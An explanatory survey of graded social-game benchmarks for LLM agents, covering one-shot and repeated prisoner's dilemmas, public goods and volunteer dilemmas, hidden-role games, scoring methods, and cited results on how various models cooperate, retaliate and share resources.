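# Graded Social Games as Tests of LLM Agents: From One-Shot Choices to Repeated Play, Group Dilemmas and Hidden Roles

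## The games, and why they are put in order

Social games are small games, mostly borrowed from economics and game theory, in which each player's gain depends on what the others do. Researchers now use them to test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is an LLM that receives the state of a game as text and returns messages and moves. Most of the games in these tests are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so a player can do badly by trusting too much or too little.

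Some benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are loose collections of such games. Others form a graded series, in which each level should require an additional social ability. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. It starts with single choices between two players and moves through repeated play and group dilemmas to language games with private information. Judging a score at any level requires knowing roughly what a self-interested player would do there, which takes only a little arithmetic to work out.

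### One choice, made once

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent or confess. Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the accomplice, not the police), and confessing is called "defecting". The payoffs can be any numbers that give a lone defector the most, then two cooperators, then two defectors, and a lone cooperator the least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the usual values, and Xie and colleagues also use them. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

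| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore the dominant move, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing their own move alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could earn 5 by switching to defection.

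Other games can have equilibria without a dominant move. In hawk-dove, which Xie and colleagues also include, two players contest a prize worth 4, and a fight costs 6. Two hawks get −2 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk who meets a dove takes all 4. The best reply to a hawk is dove and the best reply to a dove is hawk, so no move is dominant. The game has two equilibria in which one player yields, and a third in which each player picks hawk half the time. Players therefore have to guess what their partner will do, which they don't need to do in the prisoner's dilemma.

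Both games come first in a graded series because they are one-shot, with no later round in which to reward or punish. An agent cannot cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to earn its partner's future goodwill, and cooperating scores 2 points less than defecting against a cooperating partner and 1 point less against a defecting one. Xie and colleagues therefore treat this level as a baseline measure of an agent's disposition towards self-interest, cooperation, reciprocity, trust or caution. The measure is imperfect. A model could cooperate because its training left it with a cooperative leaning or because it misread the payoffs, and the move looks the same either way.

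### The same choice, ten times

Suppose the same two players play ten rounds and see each other's past moves. Each earns a total of 30 if both always cooperate, but only 10 if both always defect. The number of rounds is called the game's horizon, and it matters a great deal whether the players know it.

If they do, cooperation unravels from the last round backward. No round follows round ten, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that both players defect in all ten rounds.

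People rarely play that way. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. The argument also makes the strong assumption that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, and a small doubt is enough to change the answer.

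Suppose the partner plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Constant defection earns 5 once and then 1 nine times, for a total of 14. Constant cooperation earns 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. So an agent that cooperates until near the end and then defects is not playing badly. Neither is one that defects from the start, if it has good reason to expect its partner to do the same.

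Now remove the known ending. After every round the game continues with probability p, and both players use permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for ever. (This rule has the name "grim trigger".) A player who keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p).

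Multiplying both by (1 − p), cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, that is, when

p ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting in the current round, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. With p at 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperation earns an average of 30 in total, compared with 14 for defection. The fixed game, in which backward induction led to defection in every round, also had ten rounds. The only difference is that players here don't know in advance which round will be the last.

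A milder punishment deters defection only if the game is expected to last longer. Against Tit for Tat, a player can defect once and get 5, cooperate in the next round and get 0, then return to mutual cooperation in the round after that. Over the first two rounds, this brings 5 while steady cooperation brings 3 + 3p, so the player gains nothing by defecting only when p is at least two thirds.

Even so, cooperation is not the one correct answer. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game, since neither gains by cooperating alone. A family of results known as folk theorems shows that for any share of rounds between none and all, some equilibrium has the players cooperating in exactly that share. Anyone who scores repeated play therefore has to decide what counts as good play, and against which partners.

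The repeated level should add memory and conditional response to what the first level tests. Xie and colleagues look for agents that change their moves in response to earlier rounds, retaliate, forgive, and repair a relationship after a lapse. Repetition also changes what an opening move can mean. Cooperation in round one may be generosity, or it may be the first step in a plan that benefits the agent nine rounds later.

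### Five players and a shared pot

The public goods game is the prisoner's dilemma's best-known relative for larger groups. In the version that Xie and colleagues use, five players receive 10 tokens each, and each puts any number of them into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and every player receives a fifth of it, whether or not they gave. A player who gives c tokens therefore ends the round with

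10 − c + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) / 5.

A token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, but only 0.32 of it returns to the giver, who is 0.68 worse off. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for this dilemma. The multiplier R must be larger than 1, or the group would gain nothing from the pot, and smaller than the number of players N, or givers would get back at least as much as they put in. The giver's net return on each token, R/N − 1, is then negative, so giving nothing is the dominant move, as defection was before.

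When players give either everything or nothing, the payoffs run as follows.

| Players who give all 10 | Each giver gets | Each non-giver gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | – | 80 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 74 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 19.6 | 68 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 16.4 | 62 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 56 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |

Free-riding means sharing in the benefit without contributing to it. In the second row, one player free-rides while the other four give everything. The free-rider gets 22.8, which is 6.8 more than if they had given too, and each of the four givers gets 3.2 less. In the third row, just two free-riders are enough to leave the three remaining givers with 9.6 each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody had given anything.

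Repetition helps less in the public goods game than in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who retaliates hurts only the player who defected. In the public goods game, a player can retaliate only by giving nothing, which takes 3.2 tokens a round from every other member of the group, including those who kept giving. This protest also looks just like free-riding, so the others have to work out whether the player is greedy or angry at somebody else's greed, and they may well stop giving too.

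At the group level, an agent has to reason about what the group is doing as well as what a partner did. It has to judge whether enough others will give, who is shirking, what kind of agreement might hold, and how to weigh its own return against the total. A model that reciprocates well with one partner could still play badly with four. Xie and colleagues describe this level similarly, as contribution, coordination and the response to free-riding under shared risk.

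### Cards, values and roles that others cannot see

So far, the players have known everything about the game except each other's next moves. In games of incomplete information, some players know things about cards, values or roles that others do not.

Kuhn poker is about the smallest game in which this matters. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players put in one chip each and receive one card each. A player may then bet, in the standard game one more chip, and the other may call or fold. A player with the queen knows that the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three. Three out of every four bets then come from a king, so seeing a bet raises the chance that the opponent holds the king from a half to three quarters. Calling wins three chips (the two opening chips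 and the bet) a quarter of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time. The expected gain is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, so the player with the queen does no better by calling than by folding. This is why a sound player must sometimes bet with the worst card in the deck.

Private values work in a similar way. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays their own bid, a player who values the item at 80 and bids 80 gains nothing by winning. A lower bid leaves a profit but risks losing the item, so the best bid depends on how much the rivals value it. With four bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the textbook equilibrium is for each to bid about three quarters of their value, which is 60 for this player.

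Hidden-role games add teams and conversation, as players talk and vote to find or conceal allegiances. The standard example is Werewolf, in which each player secretly receives a role. The seven-player version that Xie and colleagues use has two werewolves, one seer and four ordinary villagers. Every night the werewolves remove one player and the seer learns the role of another. Every day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote one player out. The villagers' side wins when both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players.

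If play opens with a night, the village must vote out a werewolf at each of the first two votes to win. Six players reach the first vote, and a mistake there leaves two werewolves against three others, then two against two after the next night, which ends the game. A mistake at the second vote also loses the game. A village that voted at random would win one time in twelve (a third for the first vote, a quarter for the second). Doing better depends almost entirely on getting information out of what players say, when two of them have every reason to lie.

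These games call for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to act on it. The beliefs can be nested. A werewolf needs to know what the villagers think. A seer who wants to speak up needs to judge what the villagers will think the seer is trying to make them believe, since a werewolf can also claim to be the seer. Huang and colleagues include a game in which the levels of nesting are easy to count. Each player names a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to average 50 says 33, and someone who expects the others to have thought of that says 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium, but 0 is a poor choice if most players stop after one step.

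Players need some theory of mind before the fourth level, even though nothing is hidden in that last game; hawk-dove already required it. Private information makes theory of mind much harder to do without and introduces deception as a move in its own right. In the scheme of Xie and colleagues, the last step should add updating beliefs on evidence, persuading, forming alliances and misleading people. Language also starts to matter most here, since an agent can play a prisoner's dilemma without talking, but very little of Werewolf remains without the discussion.

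### How a language model takes part

A program runs the game and sends a model a prompt each time the model must move. Xie and colleagues use one prompt template for all their games. It sets out the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds and any private information, followed by the full record of past moves, payoffs and public messages. The model returns a message to the other players (left empty where talk is not allowed), a move from the permitted list, and a short explanation of that move. The program collects everyone's moves, works out the payoffs, adds the results to the record and sends the next prompt. *LLMsPark* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same loop, with a memory that holds what the other agents have said and done.

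Several details of this set-up affect what a score means. The model retains nothing of the game between prompts, so "memory" at the repeated level is mostly the use of a record supplied in the prompt. Messages are not binding, so a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs. The model's explanation of a move may not reflect how it chose that move. Xie and colleagues also state the number of rounds in the prompt, so backward induction applies to their ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the 0.5 threshold does not. Finally, the prompt tells the agent to maximise its own total payoff, so a model that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma may be showing goodwill, but it is also failing to follow that instruction.

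Payoffs are one way to keep score. Where games have winners, researchers often use an Elo rating, a number estimated from wins and losses that was first designed for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a 100-point lead the exponent is −0.25 and the result is 0.64, so in a game without draws the stronger player should win about 64% of the time. After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score). Chen and colleagues start every model at 1000 and set K to 32, so a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 11.5 points by winning and drops about 20.5 by losing. Only differences within one opponent pool, the fixed set of models or programmed players that an agent meets, have a meaning. A rating of 1200 among weak players cannot be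 set beside 1200 among strong ones.

Elo fits Werewolf or poker well enough, but it fits mixed-motive games awkwardly. If the player with the higher payoff counts as the winner, two cooperators who earn 3 each draw, and so do two defectors who earn 1 each, even though the prisoner's dilemma is about the difference between those outcomes. An agent that always defects can never lose under this rule, because its partner never earns more than it does. Tit for Tat can never win, because it never defects more often than its partner has, yet it came first in both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, which ranked strategies by total payoff.

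### Series and collections

Many benchmarks include the games described here without ranking them. Huang and colleagues' GAMA-Bench has eight, divided by type: cooperative games, "betraying" games such as the public goods game, and sequential games in which players take turns. They count theory of mind, arithmetic and strategic reasoning among the abilities that all eight require, so no game builds on another. The overall score is a plain average. Gemini-1.5-Pro, the best of the 13 models they tested, got 69.8, with results from 26.9 in the sealed-bid auction to 100 in the public goods game. Their scoring also favours the equilibrium, so a model that contributes freely to the pot loses marks, whereas Xie and colleagues count contributions in an agent's favour.

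LLMsPark, by Chen and colleagues, is also a collection of games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, the stone-taking game Nim, the dictator game (one player divides a sum and the other has no say) and Who Is Spy, a hidden-role game about secret words. Each game has its own ranking.

A graded series of games rests on a stronger claim than a collection does, which is that each level adds a new source of difficulty, first repeated play, then a group, then hidden roles. If that claim is true, when an agent does well on one level and badly on the next, the failure should be due to whatever the second level added. Results from a collection show only which games a model plays better or worse.

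Whether the levels build on one another has to be tested, and even the first step, from a single round to repeated play, is uncertain. Chen and colleagues rated 14 models, most of them small and all now long outdated, on both the single-round and the multi-round prisoner's dilemma. Phoenix-Inst-Chat-7B ranked first in the single-round game and last in the repeated one, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went from second-last to second. We would not expect a model to do badly in one round and well over many if the repeated game were just the single choice with memory added.

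## Repeated two-player games: reciprocity, forgiveness and taking turns

An agent in a one-shot game moves before seeing its partner do anything. When the same two players meet for ten rounds, we can also see how the agent responds to a defection, whether it cooperates again, and what it does as the end approaches. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) ran the main early experiment in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 period, which are all much older than the 2025 journal version and a poor guide to how current models behave. The design is still worth knowing because later studies reuse it and because it shows how much the results depend on the choice of partner.

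### Ten rounds with GPT-4

The experiment used 144 games in which each of two players has two options, sorted into six families. In the win-win family, one outcome is best for both players. Another family consists of prisoner's dilemmas. In "biased" games, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The other three families are games where one player has an advantage, games with no stable outcome, and games where the best joint result is only each player's second choice. Every model played every other model and a copy of itself for ten rounds, for a total of 1,224 games. The prompt gave the payoffs in words, the number of rounds and the earlier moves, and called the options J and F. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing.

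A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had made the moves best for it in every round. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.992 in the win-win games and 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family, but only 0.798 in the biased games and 0.763 in the "second-best" ones. The score counts only the model's own points, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns most by defecting against a cooperator every round, so the 0.871 measures how well GPT-4 served its own interest rather than how much it cooperated.

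Akata and colleagues then looked closely at one prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the other player scores 0. They added three programmed players. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine.

GPT-4 cooperated in every round with the unconditional cooperator and with a copy of itself, so each player scored 80 points. Against the one-time defector, it cooperated in round one, scored nothing, and then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. GPT-4 was just as reluctant to forgive when the researchers relabelled or reordered the options, added a cover story or lengthened the game.

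Akata and colleagues call this play unforgiving, but it also scored more than forgiving would have. If GPT-4 had retaliated once and then cooperated, both players would have finished on 74. The programmed partner was going to cooperate whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 didn't need to win back its cooperation. When told in advance how this partner would play, GPT-4 defected in every round, which scores 95. It began to cooperate again when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

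A fairer test of forgiveness needs a partner whose cooperation depends on being forgiven, such as Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. GPT-4 would have earned 50 points by retaliating nine times and 72 by overlooking the first defection.

### What a record of moves can show

Suppose a partner defects only in rounds three and six. The table shows how four well-known strategies would respond (C for cooperate, D for defect). Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches otherwise.

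| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Unconditional cooperation | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit for Tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Permanent retaliation | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |

All four strategies make the same moves until the partner defects, so an evaluator who sees only games without a defection cannot tell an agent that tolerates anything from one that never forgives. Even one defection is not always enough, because permanent retaliation and win-stay, lose-shift still make the same move in round six and differ only after the partner's second defection.

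Both programmed players in the GPT-4 experiment were needed to distinguish permanent retaliation from Tit for Tat and from win-stay, lose-shift. Against the constant defector, GPT-4 defected in nine rounds of ten. That fits Tit for Tat and permanent retaliation, but win-stay, lose-shift would have kept switching. Against the one-time defector, GPT-4 again defected nine times. That fits permanent retaliation and win-stay, lose-shift, but Tit for Tat would have returned to cooperation in round three. Permanent retaliation is the only one of the three strategies that fits both records.

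Real records are messier. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, play ten-round dilemmas against copies of themselves. They compared 20,000 sets of ten moves with unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, Tit for Tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Sometimes several strategies fitted at once, and often none did. For the records that fitted nothing, a small neural network, trained on artificial games, picked the closest strategy. It supplied 94.6% of all the Tit for Tat labels. Han and colleagues accordingly treat a label as a resemblance and make no claim that the model is following the rule. (They also found that merely rescaling the payoffs changes how the models play.)

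The classification also depends on which strategies are candidates. The four candidates did not include permanent retaliation, so a model that played it would have been classified as playing another strategy or as a poor fit. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the same four strategies, trains its classifiers on games with up to 5% random errors, and focuses on cases where the classifier is more than 90% confident. This removes doubtful cases, but a classifier can still be confident in a wrong label if the model's actual strategy is not among the options.

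Economists often use another method to estimate what share of a population follows each strategy on a list. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies it to people playing a dilemma of unknown length against an AI. When the players could talk only before the game, an estimated 55.6% of people used permanent retaliation. When they could talk throughout, that share was 43.2 percentage points lower, and unconditional cooperation became the most common strategy at 40.1%. People may have become more tolerant of defection, but if talking also made defections rarer, the estimate rests on less evidence, because permanent retaliation and unconditional cooperation differ only after a defection.

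### Taking turns, and predicting the partner first

In the Battle of the Sexes, players can reciprocate in another way, by taking turns. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In Akata and colleagues' version, meeting at the football earns the football fan 10 points and the ballet fan 7, meeting at the ballet reverses those scores, and going to different places earns both nothing. People often settle into alternating, which earns each player 85 points over ten rounds.

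GPT-4 did not take turns with a programmed partner that alternated. It chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, matched the partner in five and earned 50 points. To check whether it had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move. Its predictions were right from round five onwards, or from round three when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. GPT-4 could therefore predict its partner's moves and still fail to use those predictions when choosing its own.

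The researchers then combined the two steps in a procedure they call "social chain-of-thought" prompting, in which GPT-4 first predicted its partner's move and then used the prediction to choose its own. GPT-4 now alternated from round five, matched its partner in eight rounds of ten and earned 71. But when the seats were swapped, with the alternating player first and GPT-4 second, they matched in only three rounds of ten.

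The prompt also helped with human partners. In an online experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of each game. The researchers told them they might face a person or a machine, but all of them faced GPT-4, either with the prediction step or without it. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the version that predicted first, with an estimated effect of 0.74 (95% interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, the estimated effect on their scores was 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51), so the prediction step may have made no difference. Mutual cooperation in that game was slightly more common with the predicting version, and people were more likely to take that version for a human.

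The evidence on taking turns is thinner for later models. *FAIRGAME* (2025) includes a repeated Battle of the Sexes in which Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end, GPT-4o was moderately coordinated and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These results don't show whether any of the models took turns, since two players also match every time if one always gives way.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, often predict their partner's behavior without being asked. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 through 250 prisoner's dilemma games against five programmed opponents. Each game lasted thirty rounds, but the model was told only that the game would probably continue, and it saw only the ten most recent rounds. After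 each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured the probability it assigned to each type of opponent and its own probability of defecting. Its estimate of the opponent tended to shift before its choice of move, the same order that the prediction prompt had imposed on GPT-4.

Predicting first helps only if the prediction is right. Against Tit for Tat, the model's final guess about its opponent's strategy was wrong in almost half of the rounds. In about 95% of those rounds, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly concluded that its opponent always defected, so it kept defecting.

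The model could not have avoided some of these mistakes from the record alone. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a Tit for Tat player and a constant defector have made the same ten moves. The model could tell them apart by cooperating once, because Tit for Tat would cooperate in the next round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would lose one point in the round where it cooperated. Showing the model a longer record might not help. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds, argues that longer recall makes models less willing to cooperate.

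### Newer models and tournaments

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest recent comparison, covering 25 models. It uses the prompt structure of the GPT-4 experiment with a larger pool of opponents, which has 13 programmed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated and just after its partner had defected.

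| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first three models clearly respond to what their partner does, and GPT-5 Nano hardly does. Llama 3.3 70B, unlike the others, rewards defection. Affonso also likens Claude Opus 4.6 to Tit for Tat and the Gemini 3 models to permanent retaliation, but the two percentages can't show which of these strategies a model follows. Both strategies defect immediately after a defection, so both would score zero in the right-hand column. They differ only after the partner returns to cooperating, and the left-hand column mixes those rounds with rounds before anyone had defected.

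The results are also unevenly precise, because Affonso ran only one game per pairing for the frontier models. Those models played only against programmed strategies, while the smaller models also played one another, so the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 is measured across two different pools of opponents. Still, a model that cooperates 2.1% of the time after its partner has just cooperated would look uncooperative in any pool.

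*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) measures how often a model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These four percentages distinguish strategies that Affonso's two percentages cannot. After defecting against a cooperator, Tit for Tat cooperates, while permanent retaliation and win-stay, lose-shift keep defecting. After mutual defection, only win-stay, lose-shift cooperates. By this measure, Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model tested. It often returned to cooperating after its partner had exploited it, and also after it had exploited its partner.

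Payne and Alloui-Cros took these measurements from seven tournaments. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten programmed strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other player, and strategies that scored above average gained copies. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, which the models were given. The table gives the share of moves on which two models cooperated.

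| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the last row, the probability that the game continues after each round is only 0.25. With these payoffs, even permanent retaliation can deter defection only if that probability is at least 0.5. Gemini was therefore right to defect, and it ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had no places left by the third phase. Both are small models that newer ones have long since overtaken, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

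Which strategy wins a tournament depends on the other entrants. Two tournaments used the same programmed strategies but different language models, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. With two older models, win-stay, lose-shift grew from two copies to six. With newer models in their place, it stayed at two, while a program that works out its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply grew from two to seven. Tit for Tat finished with two copies both times. Some of the difference may be luck, because each tournament was run only once and match lengths were random.

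A forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a much larger round robin of more than 100 models and about 10,000 games. Within a model series, larger models defected less. Affonso found a similar gap among Anthropic's models, where the small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the larger models about 70%. In the round robin, GLM-4.5 cooperated often and earned a high rating, largely by persuading opponents into draws.

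None of these tournaments directly tests whether players can repair cooperation, since a programmed player rarely makes amends for a particular defection. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a small experiment that does. Each player picks a quantity, and the pair earns most if both pick 3.75. In round six the experimenters made the partner pick 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the agent retaliated with 5. In round seven they made the partner drop to 2.5, as a kind of apology, and the agent went back to 3.75. This is only one agent in one scripted game, but it shows that the agent could resume cooperation after a betrayal, which a cooperation rate alone would not have shown. In the last round the agent picked 5.25, exactly its most profitable reply.

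### Defecting in the last round

A known last round is in effect a one-shot game, so an agent told to maximise its own payoff, like those in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, should defect there. This defection doesn't prove that the agent's earlier cooperation was a trick, because cooperating was the best reply to a reciprocating partner while there were still rounds to come.

The models Affonso tested differ sharply in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% until round nine and fell to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 99 to 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. The models' figures are averages across several ten-round games, including some group dilemmas, and across all opponents. Some of the programmed opponents always defect, so a model that reciprocates would have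 stopped cooperating with them long before round ten.

Affonso calls the Gemini pattern strategic exploitation and suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not apply backward induction to the game. Results from weaker models give some support to this second explanation, so cooperation to the end in these experiments may reflect weak planning as much as goodwill. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 played the last round like any other and did not adjust when the chance of another round changed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but did not cooperate less in the last round when the end was fixed. Smaller models behaved the same under both conditions. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), reasoning models came closer to the defection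 that theory predicts for games of known length, while some ordinary chat models kept cooperating.

All of this assumes that the players know when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated steady cooperation over 15 rounds as a departure from backward induction, but the prompt had never told the models how long the game would last, so that benchmark did not apply. The revised version corrects this and reports the same cooperation, between 89% and 95%, only as observed behaviour.

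A better test is to run the same pairing twice, once with the number of rounds announced and once without. An agent that defects at the end only when the number is announced is responding to knowing when the game ends, while one that defects at the same point in both versions has some other reason. Where agents can send messages, an agent that promises before round ten to cooperate and then defects also provides evidence about its honesty that the defection alone could not.

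## Group dilemmas: shared funds, shared resources and punishment

An agent that stops giving to a shared pot in protest also hurts the players who kept giving, so groups need other ways to deal with free-riders. For example, members can agree on a limit or pay to punish anyone who breaks it.

A larger group also makes it easier to leave the work to someone else, which can make it less likely that anyone helps. In the volunteer's dilemma, which Xie and colleagues include at their group level, five players each receive 8 points if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. If every player holds back with the same probability q, volunteering earns 5 points for certain, while holding back earns an average of 8(1 − q⁴), because it earns 8 unless the other four hold back too. The two are equal when q⁴ = 3/8, which makes q about 0.78.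 In this equilibrium, each player volunteers only 22% of the time, and nobody volunteers in 29% of rounds. With two players, q is 3/8, and nobody volunteers in only 14% of rounds.

### A lake shared by five agents

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether groups of LLM agents can sustain a shared resource. Their simulation, GovSim, uses the same arithmetic for a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months.

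If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x tons in total, it will hold 2(h − x) tons the next month, so the stock stays the same when they catch half of it. For a full lake of 100 tons, that is 50 tons, or 10 for each of the five agents. If they all keep to this limit, each catches 120 tons over the year, whereas taking 20 tons each empties the lake in the first month and leaves each with only those 20. Even a purely selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back, as long as it expects the others to do the same.

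Each model played each version five times, in a group made up only of copies of itself. The table lists the models that lasted the full year in at least one run.

| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

Most of the other models exhausted the resource in the first month or two. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are now out of date. The weaker models were also at a disadvantage because the first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a group that takes everything in month one never gets to negotiate.

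When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models with the highest survival rates, over-use of the resource rose by about 22%. In a separate test where models chose a harvest on their own, even the best picked a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. In most group conversations, however, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

Another experiment drew on a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody does that?" The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which was the sustainable limit. Average survival rose by four months. But the sentence gave agents the limit as well as the moral prompt, so they no longer had to calculate it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one group that got only the number and another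 that got only the question.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment, got the same pattern of successes and failures, and also tested newer models. Without the extra sentence, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the whole year and caught 99.5% of the maximum, while GPT-4o-mini collapsed the fishery in the first month. With the sentence, GPT-4o-mini also lasted the year, and each agent caught exactly 120 tons, as we would expect if the agents simply took the amount named in the prompt.

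Most models that failed in the fishery can still manage a shared problem when it is presented differently. Curvo and colleagues kept the fishery's underlying mathematics but changed the setting to a shared house, where rubbish piles up and the agents must spend effort removing it. Llama 3 8B, which had lasted only two months in the fishery, lasted all twelve in the house, and most of the other models that had failed in the fishery also succeeded. Some groups discussed a rota for taking out the rubbish, though none of them had discussed one for fishing.

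### Working through a stock of 40

Xie and colleagues have a resource game too, with four players, twelve rounds and a starting stock of 40. Each player takes between 0 and 10 units a round. If the stock is S and the players take H in total, the next stock is

S − H + 0.3 × S × (1 − S/60),

with a ceiling of 60. At 40, the regrowth is 0.3 × 40 × (1 − 40/60) = 4, so the four players can take 1 each indefinitely. If they take 10 each, they remove all 40 units and only the regrowth of 4 remains. (Regrowth in this game depends on the stock before the harvest. In GovSim, an empty lake stays empty.) In the next round they can take 1 more each, after which about 1 unit grows back.

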